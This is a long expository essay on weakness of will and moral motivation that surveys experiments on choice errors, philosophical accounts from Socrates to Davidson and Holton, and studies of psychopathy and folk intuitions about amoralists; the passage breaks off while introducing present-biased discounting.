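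In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let the choosers decide what counted as an error. Their main results come from 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first considered rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. One rule was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. Another, which Sen's guest breaks, was that your choice between two lotteries shouldn't change because a third is on offer. For each rule, participants said whether they wanted it used to make a choice for them or would rather choose for themselves, knowing that their pay might depend on the answer. To check that participants weren't agreeing with everything, the researchers mixed in the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the transitivity case.

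Participants selected the six standard rules about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. They then made 33 lottery choices, which the researchers had picked to lead them to break the rules. People broke a rule 30% of the time if they had selected it and 24% of the time if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Endorsing a principle had no detectable effect on whether people followed it, even though they had no self-interest or temptation to break it.

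Finally, participants saw each broken rule beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. In a later online study, 500 people did a shorter version focused on independence, one of the six rules. Under independence, if you choose lottery A over lottery B, you should also choose a mixture of A and a third lottery over a mixture of B and that third lottery in the same proportions. The table shows how people responded to their violations.

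| | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people who broke a standard rule were far more likely to change their choices than to give up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the choosers' own standards. Tiredness may explain some of the violations people did not revise. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants left 33% of violations unrevised at their first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at their last.

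The procedure could in principle distinguish Sen's guest from someone who is merely confused. If the guest were shown the rule beside his two choices, he would presumably keep his choices and say that the rule leaves out manners. The laboratory participants, who had only money at stake, changed their choices in 78% of the cases where they had broken that rule.

Online participants changed their choices to fit independence no more often than to fit its opposite, which suggests that some were deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. Those with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped independence (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did the two about equally often (27% against 30%). A revised choice is therefore better evidence of what someone wants only if she understood the rule and felt free to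 reject it.

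## Can people knowingly act against their own better judgment?

The people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory may not have noticed that they were breaking rules they had endorsed, but the smoker knows what she is doing. She says it would be better to go back inside, and she lights up anyway, though nothing stops her from going in. Philosophers have argued since Socrates about whether this can happen as she describes it. If it can't, her conduct shows what she judges best at that moment, whatever she says, because anyone who acts freely and intentionally does what they judge best. If it can, an observer who infers her judgment from a free choice may be wrong.

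### Socrates and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1924), Socrates attacks the common opinion that people can know what is best and fail to do it because pleasure overcomes them. He complains that most people think of knowledge as a slave that any passion can drag about. His argument assumes that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. He expects ordinary people to agree, because they call heavy drinking bad only because it leads to illness and poverty, and surgery good only because it leads to health.

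Plato has Socrates argue that nobody willingly pursues what he thinks is bad, and that what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance. If "pleasure" and "the good" name the same thing, one can replace the other. "He did what he knew was bad because pleasure overcame him" then becomes "he did what he knew was bad because the good overcame him", which Socrates thinks is ridiculous. The man has accepted a large evil in exchange for a small good, and nobody would do that if he had measured them correctly. So he must have made a mistake in measuring. Near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, just as near objects do.

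Someone who thinks that pleasure and duty are different goods can reject the substitution. Even someone who cares only about pleasure might feel more drawn to a near pleasure without overestimating it, just as people can see a distant tower as tiny without believing that it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Mele similarly argues that a reward that seems close can move a person more strongly than the value she places on it warrants.

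In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view plainly contradicts the observed facts, but he also concedes a good deal to it. He asks in what sense a man who gives in to temptation knows he is doing wrong. People can have knowledge without using it, as when they are asleep, mad or drunk, and Aristotle thinks strong passion puts them in a similar state. The man may also know a general rule against eating certain foods but fail to apply it to the food in front of him. Even if he says the right words, Aristotle thinks this proves nothing and compares him to an actor speaking lines, since a drunk can recite poetry and a beginner can repeat the phrases of a science he hasn't yet learned.

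On this view, what the smoker says while smoking is poor evidence of what she thinks. Aristotle looks instead at what people think before and after they act. Before the passion takes hold, a weak-willed man clearly doesn't think he ought to give in, and afterwards he is likely to repent. A self-indulgent man stands by his choice because he thinks he should always pursue the pleasure at hand. Two men can therefore drink the same amount and judge it differently the next day. Regret is an imperfect test, though, since a hangover can make a man regret an evening that he will later consider well spent.

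### Hare's argument

Aristotle's comparison with sleep and drunkenness doesn't fit someone who is alert and has the rule clearly in mind. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare argued in 1952 that such a person can't act against the rule if she really accepts it. His argument, applied to the smoker, has six steps:

1. The function of a judgment such as "I ought to stop" is to guide conduct.
2. A judgment guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
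3. Only a command to oneself, such as "Let me stop", answers that question. No statement of fact does.
4. So "I ought to stop" entails "Let me stop", and anyone who accepts the first must accept the second.
5. Accepting a command to oneself sincerely means carrying it out, if the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able to.
6. So if she is able to stop and doesn't, she doesn't really judge that she ought to.

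If Hare is right, a person who freely does something must, as a matter of logic, have thought she ought to do it, so her conduct is more than good evidence of her moral judgments.

Hare explained apparent exceptions in two ways. Some people can't do what they think they ought to. His example is Medea, the heroine of Greek myth, whose passions he thought left her literally helpless. Others use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense. If the smoker says "I know I ought to stop" in this sense, she means only that most people, or the people whose opinions count, would say so, and she isn't making a judgment of her own.

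Both things happen, but they don't seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher, imagined himself at a college dinner where the ice cream is divided into one segment per person. He is tempted to take two segments and does, without losing control of himself or snatching the ice cream and wolfing it down. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote.

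The example works better against Hare's first explanation than against his second. Austin is obviously not overpowered by desire as Medea is, but he says only that taking two segments might conceivably go against his principles, and a diner who sees nothing wrong with it isn't acting against his judgment. A better counterexample would be a diner who would condemn a colleague for taking two segments and feels ashamed as he does it himself. Hare could still insist that this man either couldn't help it or didn't sincerely judge it wrong. But if Hare says this about every case, whatever the person is like, his claim is true only because of how he uses "sincerely".

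Hare thought that anyone who rejected his conclusion would have to deny that value judgments guide conduct at all. Doing what you think is the worst thing possible would then be no stranger than judging one nearby stone to be the roundest and picking up another. Michael Bratman agrees that this would be unacceptable, because deliberating about what is best would then have no closer connection to action than deliberating about what is chic.

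A view between these positions seems possible, because steps 2 and 5 are too strong. A map's function is to guide walkers, and it still has that function when someone reads it correctly but takes a prettier path. Value judgments could likewise guide conduct most of the time and sometimes fail to. The dispute over motivational internalism is a separate one, about how closely value judgments must be connected to motivation.

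### Davidson's two judgments

Donald Davidson tried to keep a close connection between judgment and action while allowing for weakness of will. By the definition in his 1970 essay, a person acts incontinently in doing b if she does b intentionally, believes she could do a instead, and judges a better than b, all things considered. He was certain that people act this way. But he also found two principles very plausible, and together they seem to make it impossible:

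- **P1.** Someone who wants to do a more than b, and believes she is free to do either, will do a if she intentionally does one of them.
- **P2.** Someone who judges that a is better than b wants to do a more than b.

Suppose the smoker judges that stopping is better than smoking. By P2, she wants to stop more than she wants to smoke. By P1, if she thinks she is free to do either and intentionally does one of them, she will stop. So she never intentionally smokes while judging that stopping is better.

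Davidson's solution distinguishes a judgment made "all things considered" from an unconditional one. When the smoker deliberates, she makes conditional judgments, each tied to a reason. Stopping is better in light of the damage to her lungs, and smoking is better in light of the pleasure. These don't contradict each other. She can then judge that, in light of everything she considers relevant, stopping is better. This judgment is still conditional, because it is about which option her reasons support. The unconditional judgment that stopping is better doesn't follow logically from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to a detective who sees that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't yet concluded that Mustard did it.

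P2 applies only to unconditional judgments, so the apparent contradiction disappears. The smoker judges that her reasons favor stopping, yet concludes unconditionally that smoking is better, and smokes. Her judgments are consistent, but she is irrational because she has broken what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the relevant reasons available. The pleasure gives her a reason to smoke but, by her own judgment, not an adequate reason to smoke rather than stop.

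If Davidson is right, an observer who sees someone act freely can always infer that she unconditionally judged the act better, but not that she thought her reasons favored it. The smoker who lights up, for example, may have thought her reasons favored abstaining. The judgment about reasons seems the better guide to a person's values, because it takes account of everything she cares about.

Many philosophers think Davidson didn't go far enough. Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend points out that his reasons for abstaining seem stronger, and asks how he can have thought it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't stupid and thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that Sam has stopped short of a conclusion, as the detective did. He seems to have judged unconditionally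 that abstaining is better, and P1 and P2 rule out his drinking after such a judgment. David Pears also argued that people can act against unconditional judgments, and called this "last-ditch akrasia".

### Why believe Sam?

Sam's case depends on taking his word for what he thinks. Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, asks why we should trust a person's assent to a judgment more than his behavior. Sam might be confused, deceiving himself, or have briefly changed his mind. The psychologist George Ainslie's work makes the last of these plausible. He found that the pull of a reward rises steeply as it gets close, so someone who on Tuesday prefers a sober Sunday night may prefer to drink by the time he walks into the bar. If his judgment changes along with his preference, then drinking goes against what he thought before and will think afterwards, but not against what he thinks at the time.

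Tenenbaum thinks akrasia, or knowingly acting against one's own better judgment, is common, and argues for it with the example of a divorce lawyer whose famous client has told him racy stories about her marriage. The lawyer knows that repeating them would be unfair to her and could end his career, and he has resisted the temptation many times. At a party where everyone is gossiping, he tells one of the stories and regrets it at once. Anyone who denies that this is akrasia has to say that the lawyer dropped a stable, well-grounded judgment without learning anything new, for reasons he could easily see were bad, and took it up again a moment later. That explanation is more complicated, and it makes him at least as irrational as if he had acted against his judgment.

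The argument is persuasive in the lawyer's case because his judgment was steady and his lapse was brief. It would be much weaker for someone who had gone back and forth about gossip for years, since another change of mind would not be unusual. The smoker's case falls in between, because her opinion of smoking is stable but so is her habit. People also do talk themselves into things at the last minute, even though doing so is irrational, so the tidier explanation won't always be true.

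### Weakness and compulsion

In a 1977 paper, Watson accepted that people intentionally act against their better judgment but denied that they do so freely. Tappolet's *Weakness of Will* sets out his argument. Suppose a woman drinks against her better judgment. If she chose not to resist, Watson says, she had changed her mind about what was best. If she didn't try hard enough because she thought the effort wasn't worth it, she had also changed her mind. If she underestimated the effort required, that is a different fault from weakness. The only explanation left, he concludes, is that she was unable to resist.

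Watson still distinguished weakness from compulsion. A weak person gives in to desires that she could have resisted with normal self-control, and we can blame her for not developing it. Normal self-control wouldn't be enough to resist a compulsive desire. If he is right, the fact that the smoker had a cigarette is evidence about her self-control and doesn't show that she judged smoking best. Watson would accept that she meant what she said but deny that she smoked freely, and Hare would disagree with him on both points.

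Watson's first step, that a woman who chooses not to resist must judge that not resisting is best, is open to question. Anyone who believes in akrasia will say that she can choose not to resist while judging that she should. Watson could reply that this only repeats the puzzle, since we still don't know why she chose as she did. Mele's answer, that near rewards motivate people more than people think they should, explains part of her choice. But if her motivation is very far out of line with her judgment, it begins to look like an outside force, and we again have to worry that she was compelled.

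*Weakness and compulsion*, a reply to Watson, defends the ordinary view that compulsive people can't control their actions by their choices. By that standard, a smoker who would put out her cigarette if a child sat down beside her is probably not compelled. Her reason for smoking may also help show whether she is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, August Gorman takes from Watson the idea that people usually act on a desire to satisfy it, whereas a compulsive person acts only to get rid of it. This distinguishes a smoker who enjoys the cigarette from one who only wants the craving to stop.

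Even someone who can't do what she thinks best may have other choices. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Weakness of the Will*, Bob thinks he should order a salad but is tempted by a hamburger, a steak and a pork sandwich, and orders the steak. Even if he was unable to order the salad, he wasn't necessarily compelled to order the steak, because he might have been able to order the hamburger. His order could then be evidence that he likes steak more than hamburgers, but it would be no evidence of whether he thinks he should be eating meat.

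### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that philosophers had confused weakness of will with akrasia, which is acting against one's better judgment. In his view, weakness of will means giving up a resolution too easily. A resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later, as when she decides on Monday to run on Tuesday because she knows she will feel lazy. She is weak-willed if she then stays at home because she feels lazy, but not if she stays at home because she has broken her leg.

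Acting against one's judgment and breaking a resolution can each occur without the other. *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2010) describes a smoker who sincerely admits that continuing isn't best for her but has never resolved to quit. She is akratic, but she isn't weak-willed by Holton's original definition. If the runner decides on Tuesday that a rest would do her more good, and rests, she breaks her resolution without acting against her current judgment. A researcher who compared only Tuesday's judgment with Tuesday's conduct would find no gap between them.

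Alison McIntyre argued in 2006 that a runner who stays at home would usually do better to admit that she ought to run. She called it "a modest accomplishment" to stay clearheaded about one's reasons while giving in. If she is right, some people may show a wider gap between judgment and conduct than others because they are more honest with themselves.

Tenenbaum doubts that breaking a resolution is a fault in itself. He imagines a man with anorexic tendencies who resolves to eat no more desserts, although they would do him no harm. When one arrives, he decides that he should enjoy himself more and eats it, which seems sensible. Holton can answer that the man had good reason to give up his resolution, so he didn't do so too easily. Tenenbaum replies that when someone does show weakness in revising a resolution, they are usually also acting against a better judgment, such as the judgment that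 they shouldn't trust their own reasoning when dessert is in front of them.

Holton also claimed that his definition matched what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will". Mele tested this with surveys and argued that people use the phrase both for acting against one's judgment and for acting against one's plans. May and Holton then ran experiments and concluded that neither view was quite right. People are more inclined to speak of weakness when someone acts against her judgment or breaks a resolution, but neither is enough on its own, and it also matters whether the act is morally good or bad. Someone who calls a friend weak may therefore be partly expressing disapproval of the act, so everyday talk of weakness is not a neutral guide to the friend's state of mind.

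### Huckleberry Finn

In all these cases the judgment seems sensible and the conduct a lapse. Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* describes the reverse. Huck, a white boy from a slaveholding town, is traveling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that Jim rightfully belongs to Miss Watson and that helping him wrongs her. He sets off to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says white. He feels that he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

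Jonathan Bennett brought the case of Huckleberry Finn into philosophy in 1974. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder later used the term "inverse akrasia" for doing the right thing against one's own mistaken judgment. Aristotle had noticed something similar in a play by Sophocles, in which Neoptolemus agrees to tell a lie for Odysseus and then can't go through with it because lying pains him. Aristotle thinks Neoptolemus deserves praise and doesn't count him as incontinent.

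Davidson would call Huck irrational. McIntyre disagreed in a 1990 paper, arguing that people can be sensitive to reasons they don't recognize when they deliberate. Huck's judgment rested mainly on Miss Watson's property rights and left out his friendship with Jim, along with much else that mattered. Arpaly's example is Emily, a chemistry student who has always thought she should finish her PhD. Emily isn't suited to chemistry and has good reasons to leave, but whenever she reconsiders, she dismisses her growing restlessness and sadness. Arpaly argues that if Emily quits on impulse, she acts rationally, because quitting fits most of her beliefs and desires and conflicts with only one. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief," she writes. Defenders of the traditional view reply that however well things turn out, Huck and Emily still reason badly, since both ignore their own conclusions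 about what to do.

Both sides could be right, because Huck's act can be a good response to his situation even though he mishandled his own conclusion. What he values is a separate question. On Watson's account, it depends on what Huck would calmly and honestly defend as part of a good life, and he might well defend Miss Watson's rights. If valuing is a pattern of feeling, attention and action, as Schwitzgebel thinks, then Huck values Jim, and his moral judgment doesn't fit that pattern.

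Tenenbaum questions whether Huck ever made the judgment. The evidence is what Huck tells himself, how he feels before and after, and what he does, and Tenenbaum sees no obvious reason to treat any one of these as decisive. Perhaps Huck was only repeating what his town had taught him, in which case he was using "ought" only in the inverted-commas sense. But his guilt suggests that he partly believed it.

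Huck Finn's judgment that he should turn Jim in falls well short of a considered moral judgment in Rawls's sense. Huck has never fairly considered Jim's side, and he learned morality from people who profit from slavery. So his conduct is a better guide to what he cares about than his stated judgment is, but the case doesn't show that conduct is a better guide than considered judgment.

Readers may also side with Huck's act simply because they agree with it. A man in the same town might conclude, after careful thought, that slavery is wrong, and hide a runaway in his barn. But when his neighbors come asking, he can't bring himself to deceive them and gives the runaway up. Few people would say that this man had valued slavery all along. But if Huck's act counts as evidence of his values because it fits his other feelings and habits, the same test applies to this man. If he has always put his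 neighbors' good opinion first, giving up the runaway is evidence that he values their opinion more than another person's freedom.

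## Can someone judge an act wrong and feel no pull to avoid it?

Huck feels guilty about protecting Jim, and the smoker wants to go back inside even as she lights up. Their judgments motivate them, but something else motivates them more. An amoralist, by contrast, would sincerely make moral judgments without being moved by them at all, so she would feel no such conflict. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could be like this.

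*Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2015) describes a possible case. Anna is buying a phone, and the cashier shows her two identical ones at the same price. If she picks the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. Anna thinks that not picking it would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong". But she feels no impulse to pick it, tells the cashier she doesn't care which phone she gets, and has no regrets.

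Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation, at least in certain conditions. If it is true and Anna meets those conditions, her indifference shows that she doesn't judge it wrong to pass over the left phone. Externalism denies the necessary connection, so an externalist can accept that she judges it wrong and is still indifferent. The dispute affects how far we can use conduct to correct what people profess, and also who can make a considered moral judgment. Anna may be calm and well informed, with nothing at stake, but if internalism is true, her indifference could still mean that she has made no moral judgment.

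Internalists think judging acts right or wrong would seem pointless if it made no difference to what anyone wanted to do, a rationale Kauppinen (2013) sets out in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*. Externalists point out that moral judgments move some people far more than others. Two people can agree that giving to famine relief is a duty, but only one may feel any inclination to give.

### What indifference can show

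The simplest version of internalism has no conditions. It holds that, necessarily, anyone who judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. An observer who knows that someone has no motivation to do an act can therefore conclude that she doesn't judge that she ought to do it. This version is much weaker than Hare's view or Davidson's P2. Hare holds that a sincere judgment guarantees the act itself if the person is able to do it, and P2 holds that the judgment guarantees a stronger desire to do the act than the alternative.

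Because the claim is weak, an observer can learn little from ordinary failures to act. The professor who ignored two of three student emails may have felt a twinge about each one. An observer can rule out any motivation only when doing the right thing requires no sacrifice, as in Anna's choice, and such choices are rare. The inference also works in only one direction, because good conduct doesn't establish a moral judgment. Someone may take the left phone just because a friend is watching.

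Most philosophers now think the unconditional version is too strong, because people who are depressed, exhausted or apathetic seem able to judge that they ought to do something without feeling any motivation. Internalists have responded by adding conditions. The table, based on *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011), gives the main versions and the conclusion each allows about someone who is completely unmoved.

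| Version | A sincere judgment brings some motivation | What follows if she has none |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | always | She doesn't make the judgment |
| Psychological normality | if her mind is working normally | She doesn't make it, or she is depressed, exhausted or the like |
| Practical rationality | if she is practically rational | She doesn't make it, or she is irrational |
| Moral perceptiveness | if she fully grasps what makes the act right | She doesn't make it, or she doesn't fully grasp this |
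| Deferred | now, or else in connected judgments, such as her own earlier ones | She doesn't make it, unless connected judgments motivated her or others |
| Communal | in her community, though perhaps not in her | Nothing about her individually |

An observer can still apply the version about psychological normality. Depression usually shows in other ways, such as neglecting work and friends, so he can check for it without relying on the person's moral indifference.

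Michael Smith's version, which is about practical rationality, is harder to apply. Smith thinks that judging an act right means believing you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. Someone who believes this but has no desire to do the act is irrational by her own standards. Adina Roskies objects that if practical rationality just means wanting to do what you judge best, Smith's claim is true by definition and uninteresting. Smith means more than that by rationality, but an observer still faces a similar problem. If Anna's indifference is the only sign that she is irrational, the observer can't tell whether she is irrational or doesn't mean what she says.

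Deferred internalism is meant for cases like this one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006). A woman works for 20 years to help the sick and poor, decides she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, but still thinks she ought to. She isn't depressed, and she seems to mean what she says. A deferred internalist can accept this case because the same judgment used to motivate her. An observer would therefore need to know her past as well as her present conduct.

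On the communal version, defended by Jon Tresan, a belief counts as moral only if beliefs like it motivate people in the believer's community. Tresan compares this to how an object counts as a planet only if it orbits a star. Planets don't orbit because of some inner nature, and moral beliefs needn't have an inner power to motivate. Anna could then have an ordinary moral belief that doesn't motivate her, as long as beliefs like it generally motivate the people around her.

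Externalists can also treat Anna's indifference as a reason to doubt that she means what she says. Most people who believe their house is on fire try to get out, though the belief motivates them only because they don't want to burn. If a man says his house is on fire and goes on reading, we doubt that he believes it. David Brink argues that moral motivation could be similar. It may depend on sympathy, which people might have lacked, and still be "widespread and predictable" because sympathy is a deep part of human psychology. But other evidence could remove an externalist's doubt, whereas no evidence could persuade an unconditional internalist that Anna is both sincere and completely unmoved.

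### When someone changes her mind

Smith's best-known argument for internalism, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), is about people who change their moral views. Jones thinks abortion is wrong and sometimes joins a protest outside a clinic. Thomson then persuades her that it is permissible. Most people would expect Jones to stop protesting, provided that she is a good and strong-willed person. Smith's argument runs roughly as follows:

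1. In good and strong-willed people, motivation reliably changes when moral judgment changes.
2. Internalists can explain this by the nature of moral judgment. Someone who comes to judge it right to help a neighbor thereby comes to want to help him.
3. Externalists have to explain it by some further desire that good people have.
4. The only desire that would keep up with every change of judgment is a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.
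5. A person moved in this way would want to help her neighbor only because helping happens to be right. But good people care directly about justice, equality and the welfare of those they love. To care directly only about doing right is "a fetish or moral vice".
6. So externalism gives a false picture of good people.

David Copp replied that someone who wants to do right can still care directly about her family. He also denied step 4, since a person could be disposed to start wanting whatever she comes to believe is right, without any standing desire to do right as such.

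Sigrún Svavarsdóttir defends something close to the desire that Smith attacks. On her view, good people want to be moral, which includes wanting to be honest, fair and kind. This desire can help turn the judgment that they should help someone into a wish to help, which may then continue independently. A good person needn't think "it's the right thing to do" whenever a friend needs comforting. Björklund and colleagues list eleven critics of Smith's argument, including Hallvard Lillehammer, along with a reply from Smith.

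The critics seem to be right that being moved by the thought that one should do something need not be a fetish. A woman who has nursed a difficult father for years may feel no warmth toward him for a week and carry on because she thinks she should. Few people would call that a vice. But defeating Smith's argument shows only that externalists can also explain the change in Jones, not that externalism is true.

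Copp also doubts that moral motivation is as reliable as philosophers usually assume. The weak correlations that Schwitzgebel and Rust found among professors don't settle this, because they come from comparing different people at one time. Smith's claim is about what happens when one person changes her view. Such changes would be useful evidence whoever is right. If an argument persuades a man that eating meat is wrong and he then stops eating it, his new judgment is probably sincere and probably influenced what he eats.

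### Does the amoralist mean what she says?

Brink and other externalists argue that we can easily imagine an amoralist, someone who judges an act wrong but feels no pull to avoid it. People have long asked "Why be moral?", and someone who asks it may accept that morality forbids an act and still want to know why he should care. Internalists have trouble explaining how he could be both sincere and indifferent.

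Internalists usually answer that the amoralist, who calls an act wrong but feels no pull to avoid it, uses moral words without making moral judgments. He may be using "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to mean what other people call wrong. An unrepentant criminal does this when he tells the judge, in a remorseful voice, that he knows what he did was wrong. Smith suggests instead that amoralists haven't mastered moral concepts, even if they can apply the words well.

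Critics find these answers ad hoc. Svavarsdóttir argues that internalists have the burden of proof, because they rule out one possible explanation of an indifferent person's words before looking at the case. One could test the inverted-commas reading by asking what Anna says when she disagrees with the people around her. If by "wrong" she means only what they call wrong, she should stop calling the act wrong once she learns that they approve of it. If she goes on arguing that they are mistaken, that reading no longer fits, though an internalist may then suspect that she cares a little.

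### Psychopathy

Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite psychopaths as everyday examples of amoralists. Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Psychopaths are good candidates for amoralists if they make moral judgments as other people do but don't care, whereas they aren't counterexamples to internalism if they can't make moral judgments at all.

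Early evidence suggested that they can't. Children as young as three can distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They think that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong even with the teacher's permission. In 1995, James Blair tested a small sample of imprisoned psychopaths on this distinction, and they tended to say that breaking any of the rules would be wrong whatever an authority said. Blair took this to mean that they couldn't tell the two kinds of rule apart, and suggested that they treated every rule as moral to look reformed and improve their chances of release. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that the answers could equally mean that psychopaths really do regard all rules as moral. He adds that later attempts to replicate the result have only partly succeeded.

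Aharoni and colleagues, in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), removed the incentive to call everything wrong by telling 109 imprisoned offenders that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, then asking them to sort the list. Offenders with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse, although those who scored high on the emotional traits of psychopathy did. Levy objects that the instructions asked which acts normal people would consider wrong. An anthropologist can describe a society's taboos correctly without sharing them, and a clever psychopath might do the same. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the offenders' performance.

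On Levy's reading, psychopaths don't, in the most ordinary sense, believe the judgments they voice. This reading doesn't depend on internalism. Levy predicts that psychopaths with no reason to make a good impression would deny, if asked in the right way, that some moral rules bind them.

Other tests show only small differences between psychopathic people and everyone else. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. More psychopathic people were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person to save several (a correlation of .16) and did slightly worse on tests of moral reasoning (.10). Both correlations are too small to support the idea that psychopaths don't understand morality, and being willing to sacrifice one person for several isn't necessarily a moral mistake.

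In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students whether such sacrifices were acceptable and whether they would make them. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifices, but no more likely to call them acceptable. This fits the externalist picture of people who judge normally but choose differently. But the participants were students answering a questionnaire about imaginary choices.

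None of these results shows a person who sincerely judges an act wrong and has no motivation to avoid it. A psychopath who robs someone may have felt a faint reluctance, which would be consistent with unconditional internalism.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

Roskies proposed in 2003 that certain patients are a "walking counterexample" to internalism. These patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain. They score normally on intelligence tests and reason about moral problems much as other people do, but they often fail to act on their judgments. Their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, doesn't change as other people's does when they see emotionally charged material. Roskies took this difference as evidence that they lack motivation.

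Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that the patients may be using moral words in the inverted-commas sense, or may be motivated after all. Skin conductance measures motivation only indirectly, so someone can be motivated without showing a skin response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people injured early in life can become violent, while those injured as adults do not. People injured as adults may refrain from violence because their moral judgments still motivate them a little, or only out of habit. Some researchers also doubt that the patients' problem is specifically moral, since they manage other parts of their lives badly too.

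Roskies answered many of the objections but acknowledged in 2007 that the evidence was inconclusive, because nobody had yet done the best-designed tests. A convincing test would have to measure a patient's judgment and motivation about the same act, preferably one that requires no sacrifice. Even a clear result would count against only some versions of internalism. The patients' brains don't work normally, so an internalist who thinks moral judgment motivates only psychologically normal people can accept that these patients judge without being moved.

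### What people say about the amoralist

In a survey of 102 metaethicists, 45 accepted or leaned toward internalism and 37 toward externalism. Philosophers' intuitions about amoralists may reflect the theories they already hold, so Shaun Nichols asked students without philosophical training about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Of the 26 students, 85% said John really understands that hurting people is wrong. When Björnsson and colleagues put the same question to 93 people online, only 48% agreed.

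They also thought the question was flawed, because John might have had some motivation that greed outweighed, and because understanding that an act is wrong may be different from believing it. So they wrote several versions of the story about Anna and asked some people whether she understands that her choice is wrong, and others whether she believes it. Between 33 and 88 people answered each question.

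| Anna in the story | Understands | Believes |
|---|---|---|
| Feels torn, but takes the phone in the color she prefers | 85% | 80% |
| Is apathetic after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% |
| Lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% |
| Is unmoved, with no reason given | 55% | 36% |
| Calls "wrong" only what most people call wrong | 51% | 45% |

Most people readily credited the torn, akratic Anna with the belief. They were much less willing to do so when she felt no pull, unless the story gave a reason such as apathy. This fits a conditional version of internalism best, but the samples were small, and the difference in belief attribution between the Anna without empathy and the Anna with no explanation could be due to chance.

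The last row makes the answers about belief harder to interpret. Almost half of the respondents said that Anna believes her choice is wrong even when she is only repeating other people's labels. When the researchers asked instead whether Anna herself thinks it is wrong, 49% said yes for the Anna without empathy, but 20% did for the Anna who copies her society. Some people who seem to side with externalists may therefore mean only that Anna knows what others think.

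*Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, an earlier paper by Strandberg and Björklund, found "surprisingly little support" for the best-known versions of internalism. The Anna study, which they also worked on, suggests that the earlier stories had left open whether the characters had some motivation. But even a clear majority would show only how people use the word "believes", and an externalist can reply that most people are wrong about what a moral judgment is.

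How people use the word still matters for interpreting surveys. If respondents apply the same standards to themselves, some will say they believe an act is wrong only if they feel some pull to avoid it, so their answers will be some evidence of their motivation. Others will say it because they know most people around them think so.

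## What evidence separates weakness of will from a preference people do not admit?

A smoker who feels some pull toward quitting may still prefer to smoke and not admit it. The act of smoking doesn't distinguish a hidden preference from weakness of will, but the two kinds of smoker should behave differently at other times.

| Situation | If she is weak-willed | If she prefers smoking and won't admit it |
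|---|---|---|
| Someone offers to put cigarettes out of her reach | She may accept, and even pay | She refuses, unless she is keeping up appearances |
| She looks back a month later | She still regrets smoking, even in private | She regrets it mainly in company |
| She decides today about tomorrow | She plans to abstain, then changes course when the packet is open | She plans to smoke, if the plan has real consequences |
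| Someone makes the harm vivid as she reaches for the packet | She may hold back | She smokes as before, having already weighed the harm |

### Plans that reverse

Economists have a formula for plans that collapse as temptation gets close. Most of their models assume that people discount the future, meaning that they give later benefits less weight. In the simplest version, each day of delay multiplies a benefit by the same number δ, which is at most 1. Present-biased discounting adds a second number, β, which shrinks everything later than today by the same proportion:

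value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the benefit a person gets today, u₁ the benefit she gets tomorrow, and so on. Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1, and she can have a pleasure worth 6 today or one worth 10 tomorrow. She discounts tomorrow's pleasure to 5, so she takes the 6 today. If she had chosen the day before, both pleasures would have been in the future, so she would have discounted them to 3 and 5 and decided to wait.

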